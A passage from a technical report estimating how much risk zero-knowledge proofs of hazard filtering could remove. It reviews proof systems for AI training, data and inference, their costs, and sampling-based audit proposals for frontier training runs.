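| No filtering | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong subject matter | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Documents the classifier misses | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Material from later training | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Pipeline error | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| False claim | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Capability regained after release | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 25 |

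On these guesses, a perfect proof of pretraining removes a tenth of the risk and an extended proof removes a quarter. The share due to false claims is the most uncertain number. If that share is f and the other six keep their relative sizes, the pretraining proof removes f + 5(100 − f)/95 units and the extended proof removes f + 20(100 − f)/95.

| Share due to false claims | Removed by a pretraining proof | Removed by an extended proof |
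|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 22.6 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 14.7 | 28.9 |
| 20 | 24.2 | 36.8 |
| 40 | 43.2 | 52.6 |

False claims are the largest single failure only when their share exceeds about 21 units. Below that, whether the proof covers later training matters a great deal. With a false-claim share of 2 units, extending the proof to later training roughly triples its benefit. A proof that covered only pretraining would do as well only if false claims made up about 18 units.

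All of these figures are probably too high. They are based on the assumption that a developer forced to stop lying would filter well, but it could instead commit to a weak classifier and truthfully prove that it ran. The risk would then come from failures that the proof misses. The figures are also based on the extended proof stopping everything that arrives in later training, although its classifier would miss some of that too.

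A share of 20 or 40 units seems too high for today's voluntary and mostly vague statements. A share that large is more plausible when a developer must make a specific claim and would lose a lot by admitting the truth, as might happen under a strict law or a treaty between rival states. For most current models, a false claim is probably not the main point of failure.

### Would developers behave differently if others could check?

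People who favour proofs can reply that this calculation assumes developers wouldn't change their behaviour. At present a developer that filters carefully gets little more credit than one that publishes a vague sentence about filtering, because customers and regulators can't tell them apart. If proofs made the difference visible, careful filtering would be worth the expense, and a developer without a proof would have to explain why. More developers would filter, and those that already do would have a reason to improve their classifiers. Proofs would then also help with failures they don't catch directly.

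In the first table, if the possibility of checking led developers to cut both the risk from not filtering and the risk from missed documents by a fifth, that would remove another 8 units and raise the pretraining proof's total from 10 to 18. If developers halved both risks, the total would rise to 30, and the indirect effect would be twice as large as the direct one.

Some evidence supports this. Biderman told Fortune that AI companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. A zero-knowledge proof would ease both concerns. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose much more than those selling to consumers, which may mean that demanding customers can persuade developers to share information. They also suggest that the big AI companies try to avoid ranking particularly low, so a company could be embarrassed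 to be the only one without a proof.

But Wan and colleagues think these companies lack incentives to be highly transparent, and they don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many topics. The average score in their index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though not all of the fall reflects changes in behaviour, because the questions and the set of companies also changed. Public scoring alone has evidently not led companies to compete to disclose more.

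Developers could also already publish the share of documents they removed, the subjects they targeted and the results of tests with and without filtering. None of this would expose the corpus or require cryptography, and IBM's score suggests that a company that cares about transparency can disclose a lot. Most leading developers publish little about hazard filtering, which suggests that the lack of a way to prove their claims isn't the main obstacle. Still, people have less reason to trust an unverified number than a verified one, so the reply is partly right.

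The indirect benefit therefore depends on someone, such as a large customer, an insurer or a regulator, insisting on a specific claim. The developer then has an incentive to filter well because it expects a credible check, but an auditor trusted by both sides could also provide that check. Proofs might even lead to worse filtering if buyers rewarded developers for having a proof without examining the filter. A developer might then choose a word blocklist because it is easier to prove, even if it missed documents that use unfamiliar terms.

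## What have cryptographic proofs of filtering and training achieved so far?

Researchers can now prove that a language model with billions of parameters produced a particular output. They have also proved individual training steps, but only for small networks or for small additions to large models. Proofs that a hazard filter ran over a training corpus are less developed than either, mainly because proving a computation takes far more work than running it.

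### Why proving costs more than running

A language model calculates with fractions, often in 16-bit formats. A proof system works with whole numbers in a finite field, where arithmetic wraps round at a large prime number, as hours do at twelve on a clock. The prover therefore multiplies every fraction by a fixed scale and rounds it. With a scale of 100, 0.73 becomes 73 and 0.5 becomes 50. Their product, 3,650, is at a scale of 10,000, so the prover has to divide it by 100, round the result and prove that it rounded correctly.

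*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a prime of about 2^255, so each number is about 16 times as long as a 16-bit one, and a single multiplication takes dozens of ordinary machine multiplications.

The field has to be large because the verifier checks the work at random points, and a cheating prover is less likely to pass by luck in a larger field. The main tool is the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 11 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1.

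- The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends the result, 5x + 3. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they make 11.
- The verifier picks a random x, say 4, for which 5x + 3 is 23. The prover sends g(4, y) = 7y + 8. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 8 and 15, and confirms that they make 23.
- The verifier picks a random y, say 6, for which 7y + 8 is 50. It then calculates g(4, 6) directly, also gets 50, and accepts.

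A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a wrong formula at some point, and two different straight lines meet at most once. The verifier has 2^255 numbers to choose from, so it would almost never pick the one where they meet. A sum of a billion terms takes about thirty rounds, so the verifier does little work, but the prover must still process every term. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation, consists of sums like this.

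Other parts of the model are harder to prove. Softmax, which a model uses to decide how much weight to give each earlier word, needs exponentials, which have no short formula made of additions and multiplications. The prover instead shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct values. The prover and verifier check this by comparing two sums at a random number β. If the model used table entries 2, 2 and 5, the first sum is 1/(β+2) + 1/(β+2) + 1/(β+5). The second sum has one term for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the entry was used, which gives 2/(β+2) + 1/(β+5). A value from outside the table would have no matching term in the second sum.

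Liang and colleagues split each input into digits and look up each digit separately, because a single table of exponentials would be too large. For example, e^−230 equals e^−200 times e^−30. Even so, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time in their four models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Multiplying by the models' weights, which is most of the computation when a model runs normally, took only 4 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59.

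These times give a rough figure for the proving overhead, which is the time a proof takes divided by the time the computation takes. Passing 512 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 13 trillion arithmetic operations, which an Nvidia A100 chip could do in roughly a tenth of a second. Liang and colleagues report that the proof took 131 seconds on the same chip, so the overhead is over 1,000. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the same estimate gives roughly 4,000 to 5,500. Proving time grew more slowly than model size in their measurements, so the overhead was lower for larger models.

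Training takes much more computation to prove because running the model forward is only the first part of each step. A backward pass then calculates how each weight should change, and an optimiser makes the changes. AdamW, a common optimiser, also keeps two running averages for every weight, so the prover has to account for three changing numbers per weight.

The prover must also show that each training step began with the weights the previous step produced. In Liang and colleagues' system, committing to a model takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. They do this only once because a finished model doesn't change. Pretraining changes every weight at every step, so with the same commitment scheme, a 13-billion-parameter model would need about half an hour per step for the commitments alone.

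### Proofs of training steps

The early results are now mainly of historical interest. Garg and colleagues built the first practical proofs of training in 2023, but only for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. When Liang and colleagues ran this system on their own hardware, it took over an hour to commit to a model with about 1,000 parameters and its data, then ten minutes to produce the proof. Confidential-DPproof (2024), which certifies that training met a mathematical privacy standard, took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters, and its auditor had to stay online throughout.

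Two later systems handle neural networks. zkDL (2023) reduced the computation needed for proofs by exploiting the regular structure of deep learning and using approximations. Kaizen (2024) proves complete training steps, including the backward pass. It took 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, to prove one step for a 10.1-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, according to a comparison by Liang and colleagues that cites the Kaizen paper.

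At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 882 × 100,000 = 88.2 million seconds, or about 2.8 years. Different machines could in principle prove different steps at the same time, which would shorten the run but not reduce the total computation. The network is also tiny by current standards. The models in Deep Ignorance have nearly 700 times as many parameters and are still far smaller than frontier models.

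More recent work avoids much of this computation by proving a less demanding kind of training called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which a developer freezes a finished model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, a square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA instead trains two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape. If the narrow side of each is 8 numbers wide (a "rank" of 8), together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The prover must still prove the forward pass through the whole model, but the optimiser has far fewer weights to update.

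*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, also called VeriLoRA, that proves the forward pass, backward pass and weight updates in LoRA training were computed correctly. The researchers extended the table method from running a model to computing the changes in its weights, and tested the system on open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest is more than 1,000 times the size of the network in Kaizen, although Kaizen proved updates to all of its network's weights.

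LoRA proofs can't replace a proof of pretraining, because they take the starting model as given. They could still help with hazardous material that enters during later training. A verifier who had checked pretraining another way could use a LoRA proof to confirm that later fine-tuning followed the stated procedure. The verifier would also need a separate proof of what was in the fine-tuning data.

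### Proofs about the training data

A filtering claim also needs a proof about the data. Three systems address this, each covering different parts of the five-link chain from raw corpus to released weights.

#### ZkAudit

ZkAudit, a 2024 system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, can prove that a model's weights came from training on a committed dataset. An auditor can also have a chosen function, such as a hazard classifier, run on that dataset. This could show that nothing in the retained corpus scores above the classifier's threshold.

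The design does not by itself show that the retained corpus came from a particular raw corpus, or that the developer removed flagged documents entirely. To show both, a developer could commit to the raw corpus and prove the filtering separately. ZkAudit comes closer to a full proof of filtering than the other two systems, but at a very small scale. Liang and colleagues report that ZkAudit took 328 seconds per training step for MobileNet v2, an image-recognition network with 3.5 million parameters.

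#### ZKPROV

*ZKPROV* takes much less computation because it doesn't prove any training steps. A trusted authority, such as a hospital, commits to a dataset and signs a description of it. The provider fine-tunes a model on the dataset and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. It then multiplies each difference by an unpredictable number and adds up the results. These numbers are derived partly from secret values in the provider's commitments to the signed description. The proof shows that the signature is valid and that the subtraction and the sum are correct.

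Suppose the weight differences are (2, −1, 3) and the unpredictable numbers are (5, 1, 2). The sum of their products is 10 − 1 + 6 = 15. If the provider secretly used a different dataset and got differences of (4, 0, −1), the sum would be 20 + 0 − 2 = 18, and the provider could prove that just as easily. None of the checks seems to require the weight differences to come from the signed dataset. The formal security definition has the same gap, since it counts a proof as forged only if the authority never signed the description.

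*ZKPROV* claims a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the approved data. The published checks don't appear to support this, because they show only that the provider holds a signed description of a dataset and has committed to a change in a model's weights. The system fixes an approved dataset in advance, but it doesn't prove that a classifier ran, that the developer dropped the flagged documents or that training used the rest. It also doesn't prove that an answer came from the committed weights. The researchers suggest combining it with Kaizen and a proof of the model's outputs, which would supply most of what is missing.

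The reported timings are inconsistent too. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 800 biomedical questions and ran the proofs on a MacBook Air. One table gives proving times of 0.84, 1.13 and 1.45 seconds for 8, 16 and 32 layers of a model. Another gives the same three figures for one, two and three datasets with 8 layers. In the comparison with other systems, the proving time is 122 seconds. The method may well be fast, since it proves so little, but we can't tell how fast from these figures.

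#### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed treatment of data. The developer commits to a fine-tuning dataset, with each example tagged by source, licence and subject. For every LoRA step, the developer proves that the batch came from this dataset and that the update followed the stated settings. A chain of hashes links each step to the next. When the researchers changed the learning rate or another optimiser setting, the proof failed.

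For fine-tuning, the system covers two of the five links, proving that training used only the committed data and that the final weights came from that training. The developer can also keep secret which examples it used at each step, though this added 6.4% to the proving time.

The system can also enforce quotas. In one test, it capped examples with a medical tag at 600 per epoch (one pass through the data). A quota of zero for a "dual-use virology" tag would work much like a filter. But the proof doesn't check the tags, so a virology paper with the wrong tag would pass. The system records a fingerprint of the program that prepared the data. This shows which program the developer named, but not that it ran on every document. The system therefore doesn't prove how the retained corpus was produced from the raw corpus.

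Akgül and colleagues report that proving each training step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Merging 10,000 step proofs into one took 8.7 minutes on four chips, and a laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. The approximations that make the training provable also raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2–3%.

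These performance figures need independent confirmation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* does not name the fine-tuned model or give its size. The default batch contains 64 examples of up to 2,048 tokens, or up to about 131,000 tokens. Liang and colleagues needed 53 seconds to prove a forward pass over 512 tokens in a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the model in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* was very small or each proof covered only part of a batch. The number of steps is also puzzling, because 200,000 examples in batches of 64 make about 3,100 steps per epoch, while Akgül and colleagues describe an epoch as 10,000 steps.

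### Proofs about a finished model

Proofs of inference, meaning a model's ordinary use, have reached larger models because they cover only the forward pass. In zkLLM (2024), a developer commits to a model's weights and then proves that the model produced a given output. *ZKPROV* lists 620 seconds for generating a zkLLM proof and 2.35 seconds for checking it, and describes the system as aimed at models such as LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Such a proof would show a customer that a company hadn't substituted a cheaper model. The same technique could prove that a filter classifier gave a document a particular score.

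Liang and colleagues build on zkLLM's code to prove how well a committed model performs on a test. Their procedure has a fixed order, so that the developer can't tune the model to the questions:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word, and what range of scores is acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the weights. The model's architecture is public.
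3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them, reports the score and proves that the committed weights produce it.

The proof covers one run of the finished model, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long training took. It needs far less than Kaizen's approach, but it proves something different. The paper's title calls the method a "proof of training", although the proof leaves out the training steps and doesn't refer to the training data. Liang and colleagues state that the proof should not be taken as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

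The figure of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model is a sum of separate timings for the main operations, run on artificial numbers with the right dimensions. The researchers estimated some of the timings for nonlinear functions from measurements at other sizes, and they didn't time a complete proof for a real model. The figure covers a single text of 512 tokens and excludes the commitment to the weights, which would take about half an hour, once per model. If each question took 131 seconds, a test of 1,000 questions would take about 36 hours on one chip. The proof applies to a copy of the model with whole-number weights, so someone would also have to show that this copy behaves like the model people use.

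To check data filtering, an auditor could test how well a model predicts virology papers. Earlier studies cited by Liang and colleagues suggest that this measure is sensitive enough. In one, further training on biomedical text reduced a model's prediction error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could also test a single document, since unusually low error is a sign that the model memorised it.

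However, high error doesn't show that the developer removed the documents. Until someone fine-tunes it, a model treated with circuit breaking can do as badly on a test as one trained on filtered data, so an auditor could not tell from a proof of the score which safeguard the developer had used.

The table compares the systems. The costs for Kaizen, ZkAudit and zkLLM are those that later papers report.

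| System | What it proves | Scale shown | Proving cost | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Training steps were correct | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step | What the data contain |
| ZkAudit (2024) | Training used committed data, and an auditor's function of those data has a given result | 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds per step | The step from raw to retained corpus, and large models |
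| zkLLM (2024) | A committed model produced an output | 7 billion parameters | 620 seconds per proof | How the model was trained |
| zkLoRA (2025) | LoRA steps were correct | 13 billion parameters | "Reasonable", according to Liao and colleagues | Pretraining, and what the data contain |
| *ZKPROV* (2025) | An authority signed a dataset's description, and the weight differences are correct | 8 billion parameters | 1.5 or 122 seconds, depending on the table | Any proof that the dataset shaped the weights |
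| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | LoRA steps used committed data and kept to quotas | 200,000 examples, model size not given | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | The filter's run, and pretraining |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A committed model gets a score on texts chosen later | 13 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 131 seconds for the main operations | Training, data, and a complete timed proof |

### Has anyone proved a hazard filter over a pretraining corpus?

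None of these systems has done so. ZkAudit could in principle run a classifier on training data, but its reported models are tiny. Verifiable Fine-Tuning handles a realistic fine-tuning dataset but doesn't run a classifier. Even at their maximum length, its 200,000 main training examples would contain about 400 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion in Deep Ignorance. A lesser-known project may have built such a proof, but the best-known work on proofs of training does not include one.

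This is somewhat surprising, because proving the filter should be much easier than proving the training. A classifier needs only a forward pass, can be far smaller than the model being trained, and handles each document separately. In Deep Ignorance, a blocklist sent about 8.4% of the documents to a small classifier. If those documents were of average length, the classifier read about 46 billion tokens, or 90 million passages of 512 tokens. Liang and colleagues took 15.7 seconds to prove each passage with their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. As a rough estimate, proving the full filter at that rate would take about 1.4 billion seconds, which is 390,000 hours on one A100 chip or a little over two weeks on a thousand.

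This would cost about $1.6 million at $4 an hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues assume for a newer chip. Running the filter itself took around 2,900 chip-hours on faster chips. The proof would therefore be expensive relative to the filter, but a large developer could afford it.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The classifier in Deep Ignorance has a different design from the models that Liang and colleagues measured, and proving many passages together might take much less computation than proving each one separately. But the estimate leaves out the blocklist, which the developer would have to prove was applied to all 550 billion tokens. It also leaves out proving that every passage came from the committed corpus and that the retained corpus contains exactly the documents that passed. Nobody has published how much computation these parts require at this scale, but a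 researcher could measure it on a small sample of documents before proofs of pretraining become practical.

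## How soon could proofs cover a frontier training run?

Published estimates of the extra computing needed to prove a large AI computation range from 2–10% of the original computation to about 500,000 times it. Most of the gap arises because the higher estimate assumes that the developer proves every operation, while the lower one assumes that it proves only a small random sample.

### Where the figure of 500,000 comes from

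*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, reviews ways for states to check each other's compliance with rules on AI. It mentions zero-knowledge proofs only briefly, because of the computation they need. The figure of 500,000 is in a footnote and is described there as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It is for inference, although people sometimes cite it for training.

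The overhead estimate is based on zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one run of the 13-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia A100 chip. The estimate assumes that this run covered a single token. The same chip can process 668 tokens a second without a proof, so proving a token would take 803 × 668, or about 536,000, times as long as processing it.

The single-token assumption looks wrong. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* says the 803 seconds covered a text of 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. Redoing the calculation with that figure gives an overhead factor of about 260. The article also reports its own test of zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, in which the proof took 249 to 341 times as long as the ordinary computation.

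Training has a higher overhead. One step of LoRA fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model had a measured overhead of 5,000 with texts of 64 tokens and 11,100 with texts of 2,048 tokens. The overhead of a pretraining step would probably be even higher, because it changes every weight.

Correcting the footnote therefore doesn't make full proofs practical. At 10,000 times the cost of training, proving every step of a $100 million run would cost $1 trillion. Bringing this down to $10 million would require proving to become 100,000 times cheaper relative to training. That would take about 17 years if the overhead halved every year.

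Proving has recently improved faster than that, at least for inference. Attestable, a company that sells proofs, reports proving 53 tokens a second on one H100 chip for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. This is about 20 times as fast as zkLLM was two years earlier, on a model more than twice the size. If training proofs improved at the same rate, they would take about eight years to become 100,000 times faster. But Attestable's figure comes from a company blog post that wasn't peer reviewed, and part of the gain comes from a newer chip, which also speeds up ordinary computation.

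There are also reasons to doubt that such gains will continue. Most hardware research speeds up one cryptographic operation at a time, and another operation then becomes the bottleneck. A design called Chimera made the sumcheck part of a proof almost 8 times as fast but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reviews 20 accelerator designs, and only three have published results on neural networks, all of an older type used mainly for images. The paper also reports that four engineering changes to zkLLM reduced the proving time only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0, and that in this version of the code, someone could change the model's weights and the proof would still pass. Some published speeds may therefore be for systems that don't yet check everything they should.

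### Proving a random sample instead

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to avoid most of this work. The developer would publish fingerprints of its computation throughout training and later prove only the parts that an auditor picked at random. Balan and colleagues describe two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that also prove randomly chosen parts of training. The June 2026 proposal, which has five stages, adds a design for very large runs and an independent record of network traffic.

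1. *Commitment.* Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification of the training procedure. The specification lists every operation in a training step, the order in which the chips add numbers and the random seed that shuffles the data. The developer can also commit to limits, such as a maximum amount of computation or a maximum share of documents that a given classifier may flag.
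2. *First proof.* The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification, which ties the published hash to a real computation.
3. *Fingerprints during training.* At every step, the developer's chips build hash trees over six sets of numbers in each layer, including the layer's input and output. The developer publishes the roots in a chain, so that it can't later change one without changing all that follow.
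4. *Traffic record.* A device that belongs to the auditor copies and hashes the data that pass between the developer's machines.
5. *Challenges.* The auditor signs the latest stretch of the chain, which freezes it, and only then reveals which positions it wants to check. The developer proves that the computation at those positions was correct.

The timing of the last stage matters because a developer that knew the positions in advance could cheat everywhere else. The traffic record matters because the developer computes all the fingerprints itself and, without an outside witness, could invent a consistent set for a training run that never took place.

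Suppose the auditor picks one matrix multiplication in layer 60 of step 41,217. The result might have 2,048 × 16,384 entries, or about 34 million, and the auditor selects 4,605 of them to check. The developer reloads the weights from that step, repeats the computation and gives the relevant rows and columns to a proving program. The program produces a proof from which the auditor learns only that the check passed. For each selected entry, the proof shows that the row and column match the published fingerprints and that multiplying them gives the recorded value. If the result went to another machine, the proof also shows that the result matches the traffic record.

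If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks would miss all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking so few entries reduces the work roughly 100,000-fold. But if only one entry in 10,000 were wrong, the checks would miss it about 63% of the time. Sampling can therefore miss rare errors that a full proof would catch. In the fine-tuning system by Akgül and colleagues, which proves every step, swapping in even one unapproved example makes the proof fail.

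The developer also has to be able to repeat a computation exactly, down to the last bit, or the repeated values won't match the fingerprints. This is hard because chips round their results, so the order of additions can change the answer. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Ordinary training software lets the order vary because this is faster.

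Earlier proof systems avoid the rounding problem by proving a whole-number version of the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead prove the arithmetic the chips performed, by splitting each number into its sign, exponent and digits and checking that the rounding followed the rules. Baker and colleagues also object that existing proofs expose a model's architecture. The new method would largely fix this, because the auditor would see only a hash of the specification, but an outsider could still work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

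Storage limits how far back the auditor can look. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 gigabytes. Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps, as proposed, takes 81 terabytes, and keeping them from every step of a 100,000-step run would take 1,000 times as much. To answer a challenge about an older step, the developer would have to replay the training from a saved checkpoint up to that step.

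### What the sampled proofs would cost

The cost estimates are for a training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, with an assumed budget of $100 million.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips |
| Fingerprinting intermediate values | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate for an improved program |
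| Storing recent weights | About $50,000 a year | Estimate |
| Proving the first step | About $1,000 | Estimate |
| Proving the auditor's challenges | About $326,000 | Estimate |

The total is about $2–10 million, or 2–10% of the budget. Only the first row is based on an end-to-end measurement, and that test used a model nearly 60 times smaller. Exact repeatability slowed training by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. The overhead may well exceed 10% with longer texts.

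Large runs often also split the work of each layer between several chips, which then add up their partial results. In tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the settings that made this addition repeatable cut the speed of communication between the chips by 64% or 89%. They expect that a custom program could avoid the loss, and that much of the communication could happen while the chips are computing, but they haven't tested either idea on a full run.

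The paper's estimate for fingerprinting, an overhead of 0.5–1.5%, may also be low because it assumes the program will be optimised. The paper gives an overhead of 1.6–3.3% for a simpler version, which would raise the top of the overall range from about 10% to 11.5%.

A working system that takes a similar approach has higher overheads. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a method that records intermediate values during fine-tuning and later repeats random blocks of the computation in protected hardware. The method slowed training by 11–36%. The two designs differ in many ways, so this result doesn't refute the estimate of 2–10%, but it suggests that single-digit overheads will take serious engineering.

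The $326,000 for challenges would pay for four kinds of check: 10,000 checks of single operations at $12 each, 500 of one layer's forward or backward pass at $60, 100 of six consecutive layers at $360, and ten of a whole training step at $14,000. These prices depend on an assumed proving speed of a million constraints per second on each chip. A constraint is one of the simple equations that make up a proof, and checking a single multiplication and addition takes about 90 of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that the speed may be optimistic for this kind of arithmetic. If the assumed speed were ten times too high, the challenges would cost $3.3 million, which is still small compared with the cost of training.

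The price of checking a whole step also looks doubtful, because the calculation seems to cover only 2,048 tokens. A run of the size described uses about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, a model with 405 billion parameters would process about 16 trillion tokens in that run, or 160 million in each of 100,000 steps. A $14,000 proof would therefore check only a small part of a step. An auditor who wanted assurance about the whole step would have to buy more proofs or add another layer of sampling.

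### Why filtering is harder to prove than a compute limit

The proposal is most convincing for compute limits. A developer that secretly trains a larger model or trains for longer leaves traces throughout the run. A larger weight matrix produces a hash tree of a different shape, so opening one position can expose it. Extra training steps produce extra exchanges between machines, which the auditor can count. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit would cost only $15,000–25,000.

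Hazardous text leaves no such traces. Training on a virology paper takes as much computation and network traffic as training on a cooking article of the same length, so the auditor has to look at the content.

#### Text from outside the committed dataset

A developer could commit to a clean corpus but then mix in other documents during training. The auditor can check for this by picking random training inputs and asking the developer to prove that each one came from the committed corpus. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, and the auditor checks Q inputs, the chance of catching the developer is 1 − α^(−Q).

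Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer that doubled its data. For the same chance, the auditor needs 49 checks if the developer added 10%, and about 46,000 if it added one document for every 10,000 it declared. The method works very well against a large hidden dataset, which is what matters for a compute limit, but a developer could hide a small hazardous collection much more easily.

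The auditor may also want to confirm that the rest of each step followed the specification. On their own, the ten whole-step checks in the $326,000 budget would have about a 10% chance of catching a developer that cheated in 1% of steps. Five hundred checks would have a 99% chance, but only a 39% chance if the developer cheated in 0.1% of steps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that verifying claims about data content would require closer to this level of checking, at least when the developer adapts to the auditor's methods. They estimate that 500 to 1,000 random challenges would cost $7–14 million. On a $100 million run, that would raise total overhead from 2–10% to around 9–24%. A government might accept this cost for a treaty, but few companies would pay it voluntarily.

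#### Hazardous text inside the committed dataset

The developer might also have left hazardous documents in the corpus it committed to. To check, the auditor picks random documents, and the developer proves what score the classifier gives each one. The auditor then has to generalize from the sample to the whole corpus.

The proposal's tool for this is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. If the auditor checks n documents, the chance that the sample understates the flagged share by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). If the auditor wants to know the flagged share to within 0.01 percentage points (ε = 0.0001) and accepts a 1% chance of error, n must be at least ln(100) / (2 × 0.0001²), or about 230 million documents.

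That number is much higher than it needs to be, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to any quantity between 0 and 1 and doesn't account for how rare flagged documents are. If the filter ran as claimed, its classifier would flag nothing in the retained corpus, so the auditor only has to look for one flagged document. If the true share of flagged documents is one in 10,000, the chance that n random documents include none is 0.9999^n, which falls to 1% at about 46,000 documents. An auditor who checks that many and finds none flagged can be 99% confident that the share is below 0.01%.

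Even an agreement that tolerated a few flagged documents wouldn't need 230 million samples. If the auditor found 11 flagged documents in a sample of 110,000, they could be 99% confident, using a standard calculation for rare events, that the true share is below 0.02%.

In a corpus of 550 billion tokens, the size used in Deep Ignorance, a share of 0.01% would be 55,000 documents if documents average 1,000 tokens. That is more than twice the number from which O'Brien and colleagues extracted their blocklist. The table shows how many samples the auditor would need for a 99% chance of finding at least one flagged document. The proving costs use the earlier figures of 15.7 seconds per 512-token passage and $4 an hour per chip.

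| Flagged documents left in the corpus | Share of the corpus | Samples needed | Cost of proving the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | $1,600 |
| 5,500 | 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | $16,000 |
| 550 | 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | $160,000 |
| 55 | 1 in 10 million | 46 million | $1.6 million |

The estimate in the last row is about the same as the earlier one for proving the classifier's whole run in Deep Ignorance, where a blocklist let the classifier skip most of the documents. A developer that needed to rule out a few dozen documents might as well prove the complete filter. It is still unclear how many documents matter.

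On these estimates, proving the classifier's outputs on the corpus is therefore affordable. Most of the expense, and nearly all of the technical risk, comes from proving that the developer trained the model on this corpus and nothing else.

### Could it be ready by 2029?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a "deployable proof of concept" could exist within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They list 13 open problems and say the date depends on three of them.

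Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider proofs of backpropagation, the backward pass in training, the riskiest part of their proposal. Nobody has proved backpropagation in the chips' own rounded arithmetic for even a million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models. The proposal overstates this in one place, implying that no proof of backpropagation exists at that scale for any network. *zkDL* (2023) covers backpropagation through a simple function common in neural networks, and Kaizen proved complete training steps for an image network with 10 million parameters. But both systems use whole-number arithmetic, which the proposal depends on avoiding. If there is a fundamental obstacle to proving backpropagation in rounded arithmetic, the team would have to redesign its protocol.

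The second problem is that exact repeatability slows training. Most of the slowdown comes from attention, the part of a transformer that relates each word to earlier ones. Making attention's backward pass repeatable slows it by 23–82%, and the target is under 5%.

The third is matching the traffic record to the developer's fingerprints. The software that moves data between Nvidia's chips has no stable, documented format, and it often sends partial sums that match none of the published values. The software's developer could add a format suited to checking, or outsiders could maintain a modified version. Baker and colleagues also list network traffic analysis among the unsolved problems of AI verification.

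Hardware faults are another difficulty. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without warning, and a run of 10 million chip-hours might have 100 to 1,000 such errors. These errors could cause an honest developer to fail a challenge, or let a dishonest one pass off a deliberate change as a fault.

Even if all of this works, the first version would cover only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It leaves out several things that large developers commonly do:

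- *Mixture-of-experts models* send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The choice depends on the data, so the developer can't write the full computation into its specification in advance. It would have to commit to the choices as they happen and prove that they were correct.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own answers, so the training data don't exist when the developer makes its first commitment. If another model scores the answers, the developer also has to prove how it trained that model.
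- *Multi-site training* spreads a run over several data centres, where different organisations may control the links that the auditor needs to observe.

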